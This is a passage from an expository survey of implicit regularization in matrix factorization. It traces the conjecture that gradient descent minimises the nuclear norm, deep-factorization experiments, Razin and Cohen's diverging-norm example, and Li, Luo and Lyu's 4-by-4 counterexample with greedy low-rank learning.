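4. As α goes to zero, this distance goes to zero as well. The flow never leaves the neighbourhood where the inequality holds, so it converges to a perfect fit, and that fit tends to X⋆.

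So the limit in the conjecture exists and has the least nuclear norm when the data come from a low-rank X⋆, the measurements satisfy a suitable RIP condition, and the start is proportional to the identity. The argument gives no rate, since C and θ depend on the measurements in an unknown way. It also does not prove the conjecture for other full-rank X_init.

### When only one PSD matrix fits

Geyer and colleagues object that X⋆ may be the only PSD fit, in which case any algorithm that finds a PSD fit will find X⋆. This can happen even with very few measurements. Suppose X is a 2-by-2 matrix and the data are X₁₁ = 1 and X₂₂ = 0. A symmetric fit can have any off-diagonal entry, but a PSD fit must satisfy X₁₂² ≤ X₁₁X₂₂ = 0, so the only PSD fit is diag(1, 0).

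In general, a positive definite combination of the Aᵢ fixes a weighted trace, as explained above in the discussion of quadratic networks. In the 2-by-2 case, A₁ + A₂ = I, so the data fix the ordinary trace.

A fixed trace does not by itself determine the fit. If the data are X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 1, every PSD fit has trace 2, but X₁₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. The argument therefore also requires a unique fit of least nuclear norm.

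Geyer and colleagues applied this to Wishart matrices, which are sums of p outer products zzᵀ of Gaussian vectors, with p > n + 1. Such measurements violate the form of RIP that Li, Ma and Zhang assume. For p = 20 and orthogonal unit vectors v and w, the average squared measurement is 440 for vvᵀ but 40 for (vvᵀ − wwᵀ)/√2, although both matrices have Frobenius norm 1. Geyer and colleagues therefore change variables and then apply another version of RIP.

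Even so, the objection can apply under ordinary RIP. Suppose we add the measurement trace(X)/√n to a set of Gaussian measurements. A matrix Z of rank k has |trace(Z)| ≤ √k·‖Z‖_F, so the extra measurement raises δ by at most k/n, which is 0.02 for n = 100 and k = 2. Every PSD fit now has the same trace, and so the same nuclear norm, as X⋆. If RIP makes X⋆ the unique fit of least nuclear norm, no other PSD matrix can fit. The RIP theorems therefore cover some problems where the choice of algorithm hardly matters.

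Quantum state tomography is a natural case, because every quantum state has trace 1. Geyer and colleagues simulated it with a 128-by-128 state of rank one and 1,536 measurements. In Frobenius norm, nuclear norm minimisation came within 0.000013 of the true state, and least squares with only a PSD constraint came within 0.000055.

The uniqueness theorem of Roddenberry and colleagues for random rank-one measurements applies when there are more than C·nr⋆ measurements, for some constant C. They credit a stronger, earlier version to Kabanava and co-authors (2016). Roddenberry and colleagues also recovered a 16-by-16 image from 2,560 such measurements by treating it as a rank-one matrix with 32,896 unknowns. A fit without the PSD constraint gave a noisy image, and adding the constraint made the recovery almost perfect.

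Roddenberry and colleagues conclude that quadratic networks need no implicit regularization from the algorithm, but this depends on the constant C. Li, Ma and Zhang trained a network on 5nr⋆ examples from a large start without success, so C is apparently above 5.

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi reply that these uniqueness results do not apply to symmetric Gaussian measurement matrices, which are not PSD. That reason is not enough by itself, because matrices with negative eigenvalues can still have a positive definite combination. But Slawski and colleagues show that with fewer than about n(n+1)/4 measurements, some non-zero PSD matrix Δ has 𝒜(Δ) = 0 with high probability, which allows PSD fits with arbitrarily large error. Every combination B of the measurement matrices then satisfies trace(BΔ) = 0, so no combination is positive definite.

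For n = 50 the threshold is about 637 measurements. The 2017 experiments with Gaussian measurements used 300 or 25, so the objection does not affect them, but it can apply when there are more measurements. Roddenberry and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Wang and co-authors that Gaussian measurements also leave a single PSD fit once m is of order n². A problem can therefore have fewer measurements than unknowns and still have only one PSD fit.

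Near the threshold, the direct check is to look for a matrix that fits the data but differs from X⋆. Eftekhari and Zygalakis simulated a problem with 240 measurements for 465 unknowns. Gradient descent from a high-rank start of norm 1 fit the data but did not recover X⋆, so the small start did make a difference in their problem.

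## Evidence from 2019 and 2020 that no norm is being minimised

Successful recovery under RIP is equally consistent with a bias towards low nuclear norm and a bias towards low rank. In 2019 Arora and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by completing matrices from too few observed entries for reliable recovery. They also varied the number of factors, which is two in the 2017 conjecture.

### Products of more than two factors

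A deep matrix factorisation of depth L writes X as the product W_L⋯W₁, and gradient descent trains all L factors. Depth 1 is gradient descent on X itself, and depth 2 is the usual factorisation with two separate factors. When every factor is n-by-n, the product can have any rank.

Arora and colleagues proved that the 2017 theorem for commuting measurements extends to every depth above one if every factor starts at αI. Under the theorem's assumptions, the limit for small starts still has the least nuclear norm of all PSD fits. In the shared eigenbasis X stays diagonal, and for L ≥ 3 its entries satisfy

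1 − aₖ(ν) = α^(L−2) / xₖ^(1−2/L), with ν = (L − 2)·α^(L−2)·s.

As before, s is minus the integral of the residual, and aₖ(ν) is the k-th eigenvalue of 𝒜∗(ν). The right-hand side is positive, so every eigenvalue stays below 1. If xₖ tends to a positive number, the right-hand side tends to zero and the k-th eigenvalue tends to 1. In the limit, ν is therefore a dual certificate.

The earlier example with the single measurement A = diag(2, 1) and y = 2 shows what depth does change. The product starts at 0.0001·I in each row:

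| Depth | Endpoint | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | diag(0.80, 0.40) | 1.20 |
| 2 | diag(0.995, 0.010) | 1.005 |
| 3 | diag(0.9997, 0.0007) | 1.0003 |
| 4 | diag(0.9998, 0.0004) | 1.0002 |

For products of depth 2 or more, the limit as the start shrinks is always diag(1, 0), but deeper products get much closer to it from the same start.

Deeper products do not minimise a Schatten-p quasi-norm with p below 1 either, as Arora and colleagues showed with a 3-by-3 problem whose measurements commute. These quasi-norms were the natural candidates for something closer to the rank than the nuclear norm is. Raised to the power p, such a quasi-norm is the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, which approaches the rank as p goes to zero. In the 3-by-3 problem, a solution must satisfy X₁₁ = X₂₂ and X₁₁ = X₃₃ + 1, and at every depth the flow tends to diag(1, 1, 0). Changing X₁₂ and X₂₁ from 0 to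 0.5 preserves the fit and turns the eigenvalues 1 and 1 into 1.5 and 0.5. Their sum is still 2, but the sum of their square roots falls to 1.93. The sum of p-th powers also falls for smaller changes and for every p below 1, so the limit is not even a local minimum of any of these quasi-norms.

The example also counts against a strict preference for low rank. Setting X₁₂ and X₂₁ to 1 gives a fit with eigenvalues 2 and 0, which has rank one and the same nuclear norm as diag(1, 1, 0). The flow from αI never reaches this fit, because the off-diagonal entries start at zero and stay there.

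### Completing 100-by-100 matrices

If gradient descent minimised the nuclear norm at every depth, adding factors should not improve recovery once the start is small enough. Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, which have 975 and 1,900 degrees of freedom. They revealed randomly chosen entries, increasing the number in steps of 250, and trained products of two, three and four full-size factors. The step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both 10⁻³. Each run stopped when the training loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million iterations.

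Depths 2, 3 and 4 all recovered the matrix when many entries were observed, but depths 3 and 4 had much smaller errors than depth 2 when few were observed. Random Gaussian measurements gave the same pattern.

They then compared the results with the least nuclear norm fit. They recorded both the nuclear norm and the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. A matrix with exactly k nonzero singular values, all equal, has effective rank k.

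When there were enough entries for nuclear norm minimisation to recover the matrix, gradient descent also recovered it at every depth. With fewer entries, gradient descent reached a solution with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimiser, and it reconstructed the matrix better. The difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depths 3 and 4 were indistinguishable.

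Gunasekar and colleagues had suggested that gaps like these might close with a smaller start, so Arora and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the starting weights by 2 and by 4. The results did not visibly change at depth 3. At depth 2 the preference for low effective rank became stronger, so the smaller start did not bring the solution closer to the nuclear norm minimiser. This result is better evidence against the conjecture than the gap alone.

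The comparison between depths is harder to interpret, because multiplying more small factors makes the starting X smaller. With weights of size 10⁻³, the entries of X start at about 10⁻⁵ for depth 2, 10⁻⁷ for depth 3 and 10⁻⁹ for depth 4. Even the smallest depth-2 start, at about 6·10⁻⁷, was larger than the depth-3 start. Some of the apparent benefit of depth may therefore come from the smaller start. Arora and colleagues allow that depth 2 might eventually match the deeper products, but only from starts far smaller than those customary in deep learning.

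A 2026 survey by Chou and colleagues reports a similar effect of depth for 20-by-20 matrices of rank 2 and Gaussian measurements. Depths 3 and 4 succeeded with close to 76 measurements, the number of degrees of freedom, whereas depth 2 needed many more. The commuting theorem cannot explain these successes, because at most 20 linearly independent symmetric 20-by-20 matrices can commute with each other, and even a rank-one matrix of this size needs at least 39 measurements for unique recovery. Chou and colleagues list recovery guarantees under RIP for depth 3 and above as an open problem.

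### How depth separates the singular values

To explain the experiments, Arora and colleagues derived an equation for each singular value of X. They assumed a balanced start, meaning that

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for each pair of neighbouring factors.

Starting every factor at αI satisfies this exactly, and small random factors satisfy it approximately. Gradient flow preserves the balance, which lets one write the motion of the product without reference to the separate factors. With G = 𝒜∗(r) for the gradient of the loss in X,

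dX/dt = −Σⱼ (XXᵀ)^((j−1)/L) · G · (XᵀX)^((L−j)/L), for j = 1, …, L.

Let σₖ be a singular value of X with singular vectors uₖ and vₖ, and multiply the equation by uₖᵀ on the left and vₖ on the right.

1. The left-hand side becomes dσₖ/dt. The singular vectors may rotate, but a unit vector always moves at right angles to itself, so the rotation contributes nothing.
2. In the j-th term on the right, the two matrix powers become σₖ^(2(j−1)/L) and σₖ^(2(L−j)/L). Their product is σₖ^(2−2/L), whatever j is.
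3. Adding the L equal terms gives

dσₖ/dt = −L · σₖ^(2−2/L) · uₖᵀGvₖ.

The exponent is 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2, 4/3 at depth 3 and 3/2 at depth 4, and it approaches 2 as the depth L grows. At depth 2, two singular values with the same gradient component uₖᵀGvₖ grow at the same percentage rate. At depth 3, that rate is also proportional to σₖ^(1/3), so if one singular value is 1,000 times larger than the other, its percentage rate is ten times higher.

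Suppose the product starts at 10⁻⁶·I in the fully observed diagonal example with targets 4 and 1. At depth 2, the smaller entry has grown about 45-fold by the time the larger one reaches half its target. At depth 3, it has grown only about 2.4-fold by that point.

Arora and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 MovieLens ratings. Singular values stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, more abruptly at depth 3 than at depth 2. This produced a few large singular values and many small ones.

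The equation does not determine where training ends, because uₖᵀGvₖ depends on the data and on all the other singular values and vectors. When the measurements commute, the same equation leads to the solution with minimum nuclear norm. The equation therefore supports a tendency towards low rank but does not prove that gradient descent minimises rank.

Theorems about the tendency toward low rank mostly concern a fully observed target. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, give conditions under which X stays close in effective rank to a low-rank approximation of the target for an interval of iterations. They define effective rank differently, as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. In the diagonal example at depth 2, this ratio stays within 1% of 1 from about time 0.8 to time 5.3, then rises to its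 final value of 1.25. Wang and Chou prove that such an interval survives small perturbations of the target. But a fully observed target has only one exact fit, so their theorem describes the path gradient descent takes, not which of several fits it reaches. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) also supports low rank over a norm as the description of the bias, but notes that a rigorous proof for matrix recovery was still missing.

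Depth has a similar effect in a simplified model of classification. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), the matrix of class scores after long training had an average effective rank that fell steadily with depth and rose with the size of the initialisation. The networks often reached low-rank solutions even though another solution had a clearly larger normalised margin, which is the classification counterpart of a smaller norm.

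### The conjecture that no norm will do

In 2019 Arora and colleagues had a theorem that pointed to the nuclear norm at every depth and experiments in which no depth minimised it. They hypothesised that no single norm or quasi-norm describes the bias, and that an explanation has to follow the path of training. (A quasi-norm satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor.)

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, turned this into a precise conjecture: for every depth above one and every norm or quasi-norm, there is a completion problem in which small steps and a small start do not ensure convergence to the fit that minimises that norm or quasi-norm. They then proved the stronger result that a single completion problem is a counterexample for all norms.

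### A completion problem in which every norm grows

The problem is to complete a 2-by-2 matrix from X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 1 and X₂₂ = 0. Only X₁₁ is free. Every completion has determinant −1, so its singular values multiply to 1, and they differ by |X₁₁|. They are therefore e^θ and e^(−θ), where θ ≥ 0 and 2·sinh θ = |X₁₁|.

The p-th powers of the singular values sum to 2·cosh(pθ), which is smallest at θ = 0 and increases with θ. The same is true of the largest singular value, e^θ. Every Schatten norm and quasi-norm, including the nuclear and Frobenius norms, is therefore smallest only at X₁₁ = 0. Other norms may be smallest elsewhere, but they all grow at least in proportion to |X₁₁| once it is large, so the near-minimisers of any norm lie in a bounded interval.

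The fits approach rank one as |X₁₁| grows, though none reaches it. The distance from a fit to the nearest rank-one matrix is its smaller singular value, which is 1 at X₁₁ = 0 and about 1/|X₁₁| when |X₁₁| is large. The effective rank also falls from 2 towards 1. An algorithm that favours low rank should therefore send |X₁₁| to infinity, whereas one that minimises any norm should keep it bounded.

Razin and Cohen showed that the sign of the determinant at the start can decide between these outcomes.

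1. Under the flow from a balanced start, a positive singular value never reaches zero. At depth 2, the equation above gives σₖ(t) as σₖ(0) times an exponential, and at greater depths a singular value shrinks even more slowly near zero.
2. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant never reaches zero either. Since it changes continuously, it keeps its sign.
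3. If it starts positive, then X₁₁X₂₂ > X₁₂X₂₁ throughout training.
4. Let d < 1 be the length of the residual vector, so that no observed entry is off by more than d. Then X₁₂X₂₁ is at least (1 − d)² and |X₂₂| is at most d, which gives |X₁₁| > (1 − d)²/d.

The loss can approach zero only if |X₁₁| grows without bound. Razin and Cohen also bound both measures of rank in terms of the loss:

| Residual d | \|X₁₁\| exceeds | Distance to rank one, at most | Effective rank, at most |
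|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| 0.001 | 998 | 0.003 | 1.007 |

A random start has a positive determinant with probability one half under any of the usual distributions. If the entries are independent and symmetric about zero, changing the sign of one row reverses the sign of the determinant but leaves the distribution the same. Shrinking the start does not change this probability, because multiplying a 2-by-2 matrix by a positive number preserves the sign of its determinant. The theorem does not apply to starts with a negative determinant.

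The theorem does not assume that the loss goes to zero, and the norms must diverge only if it does. Razin and Cohen proved that it does at depth 2 when the product starts at αI with α ≤ 1. The determinant is then positive, so every norm is certain to diverge. The divergence is slow. Once the loss is small, the flow equations reduce approximately to dX₁₁/dt = 2/X₁₁², and X₁₁ grows like the cube root of 6t. It reaches 10 at about time 170 and 100 at about time 170,000.

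### Experiments with finite steps

Razin and Cohen ran gradient descent on this problem at depths 2, 3 and 4, redrawing each random start until the determinant was positive. They reduced the step size and the starting scale together until further reductions made no noticeable difference. Each run stopped when the loss reached 10⁻⁴ or after five million iterations. At that loss, a matrix whose determinant is still positive must have |X₁₁| above 68.

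The absolute value of the unobserved entry, |X₁₁|, grew as the loss fell, as the theorem predicts. All runs at first followed the same curve of |X₁₁| against the loss, but they eventually left it and the growth weakened. Smaller steps, smaller starts, balanced starts and greater depth all delayed this, with the biggest improvement coming from the increase in depth from 2 to 3.

One reason is that real training is never perfectly balanced. Independently drawn factors are only roughly balanced, and finite steps disturb the balance even if it holds initially. Razin and Cohen extended their theorem to a small imbalance u. Their lower bound on the norms then grows only like a power of log(1/u) at depth 2, but like a power of 1/u at depth 3 and above. A comparable bound therefore requires an exponentially smaller imbalance at depth 2.

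The same behaviour appeared for larger matrices with only one entry missing. Razin and Cohen concluded that minimising rank describes the bias better than minimising a norm. They also tested tensor factorisations, which write an array with three or more indices as a sum of outer products. Training from a small start on part of an 8-by-8-by-8 array of rank 1 or 3 tended to produce low-rank arrays. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) added a theoretical account of this tendency.

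Razin and Cohen report that Belabbas proved the conjecture under another set of assumptions in 2020 but argued from experiments, without relying on the 2-by-2 problem, that it fails in general.

### Perturbing the zero

An observed value of exactly zero is a special case, so Razin and Cohen also allowed X₂₂ = ε and any non-zero values for X₁₂ and X₂₁. The determinant at the start must now have the same sign as X₁₂X₂₁, which again has probability one half for the usual random starts. As the loss goes to zero, their lower bound on any norm tends to a multiple of |X₁₂X₂₁|/|ε|, minus a constant. This limit is finite for ε ≠ 0, but for any given norm, a small enough ε puts the bound arbitrarily far above the minimum.

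If X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 1 and X₂₂ = ε = 0.01, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm has X₁₁ = 0.01 and a norm of 2. A flow with a positive determinant can only end at a fit whose determinant is at least zero, which requires X₁₁ ≥ 100. The nuclear norm is then at least 100.01, about fifty times the minimum.

### What this does to the 2017 statement

The original example with X₂₂ = 0 does not contradict the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that the endpoint of training converges to a fit as the start shrinks. In this example, training from a start like αI has no finite endpoint. No matrix of the form X = UUᵀ even fits the example, because a PSD matrix with X₂₂ = 0 must also have X₁₂ = 0. Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their result is not a formal refutation, but they believe it defeats the idea behind the conjecture.

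The perturbed example removes this obstacle, since finite PSD fits exist for ε = 0.01. These are exactly the fits with X₁₁ ≥ 100. The one with X₁₁ = 100 has the least nuclear norm among them, and it has rank one. If the flow on U tends to this matrix, it does what the conjecture predicts. The matrix with the much smaller nuclear norm of 2 has a negative eigenvalue, so UUᵀ can never equal it.

Razin and Cohen state the conjecture for two separate factors, whose product may start at any small full-rank matrix, and compare the result with all matrices that fit the measurements. The perturbed example conflicts with this version. If the product starts at αI and the endpoint tends to a matrix that fits the measurements, that matrix has about fifty times the minimum nuclear norm. A complete refutation would also have to show that the limit exists, and their proof that the loss reaches zero covers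 only ε = 0.

However, this version does not follow from the 2017 conjecture for PSD matrices. To apply that conjecture to X = W₂W₁, one stacks W₂ on top of W₁ᵀ, and the stacked matrix must start with full rank, which is 4 here. In a balanced start, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so W₂ and W₁ᵀ have the same row space and the stacked matrix has rank at most 2. The theorem about the sign of the determinant therefore concerns starts that the original conjecture excludes.

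A start that the conjecture allows can behave very differently on the same data. Give W₂ four columns and W₁ four rows, and let the stacked matrix be α times the 4-by-4 identity. The product then starts at zero. With X₂₂ = 0 as the observed value, the symmetry of the problem keeps both diagonal entries of X at zero and both off-diagonal entries equal to a common value b, which follows

db/dt = 2(1 − b)·√(b² + α⁴).

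So b rises to 1, and for every α the flow ends at X₁₁ = 0, the fit with the minimum nuclear norm. On the same data, X₁₁ goes to infinity when the flow has a balanced start at αI.

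## The counterexample and the greedy rank-by-rank description

Razin and Cohen's example counted against the idea behind the conjecture but did not meet its assumptions. In December 2020, Zhiyuan Li, Yuping Luo and Kaifeng Lyu published a counterexample that does meet them. They found it by working out the path gradient flow takes as it leaves a vanishingly small start. They also argued that the rest of training follows a greedy algorithm, which fits the data with a rank-one matrix, then a rank-two matrix, and so on.

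### One eigenvalue at a time

The pattern is easiest to see when 𝒜 measures every entry. From X₀ = α²I the flow stays diagonal in the eigenbasis of X⋆, and for an entry with target μ the earlier logistic equation has the solution

x(t) = α²μ / (α² + (μ − α²)·exp(−2μt)).

For small α, x stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to μ at about time log(1/α)/μ. (Li and colleagues use α for the initial scale of X, so their formula has log(1/α)/(2μ).) Larger eigenvalues rise earlier. If we measure time in units of log(1/α), the curve becomes a step as α goes to zero, with x equal to 0 before time 1/μ and μ after it.

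In the earlier example with targets 4 and 1, the steps come at times ¼ and 1. Between them X is close to diag(4, 0), the best approximation of rank one. The error in the larger entry shrinks like 16·exp(−8t)/α² while the smaller entry grows like α²·exp(2t), and the two are equal when both are about 1.74·α^1.2. A smaller start therefore brings the path closer to diag(4, 0) and keeps it there longer:

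| α | Closest approach to diag(4, 0) | Both entries within 0.01 of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0004 | from time 2.65 to 4.61 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000001 | from time 4.38 to 11.5 |

When two eigenvalues are close together, the start has to be far smaller. By the time an entry with target μ₁ rises, an entry with target μ₂ has grown to about α^(2−2μ₂/μ₁). For targets 1 and 0.9 this is α^0.2, and keeping it below 0.01 requires α below 10⁻¹⁰. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (not the 2026 paper with the same main title), Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) found the same exponential dependence at depth 2, for both finite steps and the flow. Li and colleagues credit them and Gidel and co-authors (2019) with showing that the rank rises gradually under full observation.

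Those calculations rely on a start that is diagonal in the right basis. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, for a fully observed target, the flow from any sufficiently small invertible start passes near the best approximation of each rank in turn. A random start qualifies with high probability if one can bound the norms of the starting matrix and its inverse. The proof would need substantial changes to cover a factor with fewer than n columns, because X₀ is then singular.

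### Greedy low-rank learning

With partial measurements, there is no fixed eigenbasis, so "the next eigenvalue" has no obvious meaning. Li and colleagues instead use the leading eigenvector of −𝒜∗(r), the negative gradient at the current matrix. Their algorithm, greedy low-rank learning, starts from X = 0 and a factor with no columns.

1. Compute the largest eigenvalue of −𝒜∗(r) at the current X. If it is zero or negative, stop and return X.
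2. Otherwise, take the unit eigenvector u for that eigenvalue and append the column √ε·u to the factor, where ε is very small.
3. Run gradient descent on all the columns until it reaches a stationary point. Return to step 1.

The stopping rule is met exactly when X minimises the loss over all PSD matrices. At a stationary point 𝒜∗(r)X = 0, so by convexity any PSD matrix Z has a loss of at least F(X) + ⟨𝒜∗(r), Z⟩. If −𝒜∗(r) has no positive eigenvalue, the inner product cannot be negative, so X is a minimiser. If it has a positive eigenvalue, adding the new column lowers the loss by ε times that eigenvalue, to leading order.

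On the fully observed example, the algorithm first adds a column along the first axis and descends to diag(4, 0). The negative gradient there is diag(0, 1), so the next column points along the second axis, and descent ends at diag(4, 1).

Earlier greedy methods pick new directions the same way but treat the old ones differently. Rank-one matrix pursuit, for example, keeps each rank-one piece fixed and adjusts only its coefficient. Greedy low-rank learning continues to train every column, so old directions can change when a new one is added.

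The greedy algorithm does not always find a fit of lowest rank. For example, suppose the measurements are the commuting matrices A₁ = diag(1, 0, 0.4) and A₂ = diag(0, 1, 0.4), with data 1.01 and 1. The algorithm reaches diag(1.01, 0, 0), then diag(1.01, 1, 0), which fits the data and has rank two. The rank-one matrix zzᵀ with z = (√1.01, 1, 0) also fits the data, because it has the same diagonal and the measurements do not involve the off-diagonal entries.

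### One path out of zero

Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns the first phase, in which the flow leaves zero. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of 𝒜∗(y), the negative gradient at zero, and let u₁ be the leading eigenvector. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- μ₁ is positive and strictly larger than μ₂.
- As X₀ shrinks to zero, its component along u₁u₁ᵀ stays above a fixed fraction of its norm. Starts of the form α²X_init always satisfy this if X_init has full rank.

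Let T = log(1/(u₁ᵀX₀u₁))/(2μ₁), roughly the time needed to escape from zero. Then for every fixed t, the flow's position at time T + t converges to a point on a path that does not depend on X_init. Every matrix on this path has rank at most one, and the path is the limit of the greedy algorithm's first phase as ε and the step size go to zero. The distance between the flow and the path is at most a constant times

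‖X₀‖_F^((μ₁−μ₂)/(3μ₁−μ₂)).

The proof treats the flow as a filter while X is small, and ends this phase before X grows large enough for the linear approximation to fail.

1. Near zero, dX/dt ≈ 𝒜∗(y)X + X𝒜∗(y). The component of X along uᵢuⱼᵀ + uⱼuᵢᵀ grows at the rate μᵢ + μⱼ. The fastest rate is 2μ₁, for u₁u₁ᵀ, and the next is μ₁ + μ₂.
2. Let X grow from its initial size s to some intermediate size s′. Relative to the leading component, the others have then shrunk to about (s/s′)^((μ₁−μ₂)/(2μ₁)). The terms left out of the linear approximation have a relative size of about s′.
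3. These two errors are equal when s′ = s^((μ₁−μ₂)/(3μ₁−μ₂)). At that moment X is a multiple of u₁u₁ᵀ up to an error of order s′².
4. Growing from size s′ to ordinary size amplifies this error by a factor of order 1/s′, which leaves an error of order s′. It vanishes as s goes to zero.

Trajectories that start at different distances from the origin along u₁u₁ᵀ therefore follow almost the same curve at different times. They cannot leave the origin in the opposite direction, as they could in a general dynamical system, because −u₁u₁ᵀ is not PSD.

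The earlier theorem on the end of training builds on this one. For an analytic loss, if the rank-one path is bounded and ends at a minimiser over all PSD matrices, the endpoint of the full-size flow tends to that minimiser. Neither theorem involves the nuclear norm, so a problem in which the rank-one path ends at a fit with a trace above the minimum is enough to refute the conjecture.

### The 4-by-4 counterexample

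The problem is to complete a 4-by-4 PSD matrix from three entries and their mirror images,

X₁₃ = 1, X₁₄ = R and X₂₃ = R, with R = 100.

The diagonal and the entries X₁₂, X₂₄ and X₃₄ are free.

**The least trace is 400.** The 2-by-2 principal minors of a PSD matrix are nonnegative. For rows and columns 1 and 4, this gives X₁₁X₄₄ ≥ R², so X₁₁ + X₄₄ ≥ 2R. Rows and columns 2 and 3 likewise give X₂₂ + X₃₃ ≥ 2R, so the trace is at least 4R = 400. The matrix with first and last rows (100, 1, 1, 100) and middle rows (1, 100, 100, 1) attains this bound. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 202 and 198, so it is PSD and has rank two.

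It is also the only fit with trace 400. A trace of 400 forces every diagonal entry to be 100, so (e₁ − e₄)ᵀX(e₁ − e₄) = 0. Since X is PSD, rows 1 and 4 must be equal. Rows 2 and 3 are equal for the same reason, and since X₁₃ = 1, all the free off-diagonal entries must be 1 too.

**Rank-one fits have a trace of at least 20,002.** If X = zzᵀ, the data require z₁z₃ = 1, z₁z₄ = R and z₂z₃ = R. So z₃ = 1/z₁, z₄ = R/z₁ and z₂ = Rz₁, and the trace is

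(1 + R²)(z₁² + 1/z₁²) ≥ 2R² + 2 = 20,002.

Equality holds for z = (1, 100, 1, 100) and its negative, which give the same X.

**The flow tends to this rank-one fit.** With each mirror image counted as its own observation, 𝒜∗(y) is the data matrix with zeros in the unobserved places. Its two largest eigenvalues are (√(1 + 4R²) ± 1)/2, or about 100.5 and 99.5. They differ by exactly 1, so the theorem's eigenvalue gap exists. (The appendix of Li and colleagues' paper prints R² where this formula has 4R², a slip that does not affect the argument.)

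The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.995, 1, 0.995). By symmetry the rank-one path keeps the form z = (x, y, x, y), and it obeys

dx/dt = (1 − x²)x + (R − xy)y and dy/dt = (R − xy)x.

The loss falls along the path, which keeps xy below 3R. If y² exceeds 9R², then x² is below 1, so y² − x² decreases, since its rate of change is 2x²(x² − 1). The path is therefore bounded. The only stationary points are (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R), and the path cannot return to zero because its loss is lower than the loss at zero. It therefore converges to (1, R) or (−1, −R).

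This meets every condition of the theorem, and the conjecture's premises follow:

- The measurements are linear, and some PSD matrix fits them exactly.
- The start may be α²X_init for any full-rank PSD matrix X_init.
- The endpoint of training converges as α goes to zero.
- The limit fits the data exactly.

If the conjecture were true, this limit would have the least nuclear norm, which is 400, but its nuclear norm is 20,002. The same argument works for every R > 1. The ratio of the two norms is (R² + 1)/(2R), which has no upper bound, so a weaker conjecture that lets the limit's nuclear norm exceed the minimum by a fixed factor is also false.

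The extra trace comes from the way the rank-one path corrects X₁₃. The path first reaches x ≈ y ≈ 10, where every entry of X is about 100 and the trace is about 400. This nearly fits the two large observations, but X₁₃ is about 100 and should be 1. Since X₁₃ = x², it can fall only if x shrinks, and y must then grow to keep xy near 100. As x falls to 1, y rises to 100 and the trace, 2(x² + y²), rises to 20,002. A second nonzero column in the factor could correct X₁₃ without increasing the trace, but the limiting path stays at rank one.

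This problem is closely related to Razin and Cohen's example with diverging norms. The upper right block of X has rows (1, 100) and (100, ?), which is their perturbed 2-by-2 problem with ε = 0.01, scaled by 100. If ε were 0, the two largest eigenvalues of 𝒜∗(y) would be equal and the theorem would not apply. In that case, a start allowed by the conjecture led to the minimum nuclear norm fit.

The counterexample is also compatible with the recovery theorems, because it is a completion problem and RIP fails for those.

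### How small the start has to be

The conjecture is about the limit as α goes to zero, and for R = 100 the flow approaches that limit very slowly as α shrinks. The exponent in the theorem's bound is 1/202. When the flow leaves zero, the ratio of its component along the second eigenvector to its component along the leading one is about α^0.02, which is still 0.48 for α = 10⁻¹⁶. The flow therefore leaves zero with two components of similar size. While X₁₃ is too large, the gradient makes the second component grow further, which corrects X₁₃ without the large increase in trace.

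When the flow starts at αI, symmetry reduces it to a few equations that can be solved numerically. With R = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁶, the endpoint has a trace below 410, within 3% of the minimum. The flow would end close to the rank-one fit only if α were below roughly 10^(−100,000).

A smaller R makes the counterexample less extreme but much easier to observe. With R = 2, the least trace is 8 and the rank-one fit has trace 10. Gradient descent reaches an endpoint with a trace of about 9.4 for α = 10⁻³, 9.9 for α = 10⁻⁴ and 10.0 for α = 10⁻⁶, so shrinking the start moves the endpoint away from the least nuclear norm.

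The counterexample therefore disproves the conjecture, but it does not make the 2017 experiments wrong. Gradient flow from a start of practical size can end near the minimum nuclear norm even on a problem where the limit, as the start shrinks to zero, has a nuclear norm fifty times larger. Woodworth and colleagues' analysis of vectors had suggested that a gap in the plots might close at smaller starts, but in this example a small gap grows.

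### What remains unproved after the first phase

If no rank-one matrix minimises the loss, then from almost every full-size start the flow eventually leaves the point where the rank-one path ends, because it avoids strict saddles. Li and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for this departure, under an assumption about how the flow reaches that point.

Let X̄ be the matrix the flow approaches, and suppose it minimises the loss among nearby PSD matrices of rank at most k, but not among all PSD matrices. Small deviations from X̄ that keep the rank at k do not grow, because X̄ is a local minimiser at that rank. Deviations outside the column space of X̄ change at the rates μᵢ + μⱼ, where the μᵢ are now the eigenvalues of −𝒜∗(r) at X̄. If the largest eigenvalue is unique, these deviations grow fastest along its eigenvector v₁, which is the direction the greedy algorithm would add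 next. Li and colleagues proved that the flow follows the greedy path from X̄ if it comes close to X̄ with a fixed share of its remaining deviation along v₁v₁ᵀ.

To link the phases into a description of all of training, they assume three conditions that they expect to hold "generically":

- Each phase ends at a local minimiser for its rank and not at a saddle.
- The largest eigenvalue of −𝒜∗(r) is unique at every stop before the last.
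- The flow arrives at each stop with the required share of its deviation along v₁v₁ᵀ.

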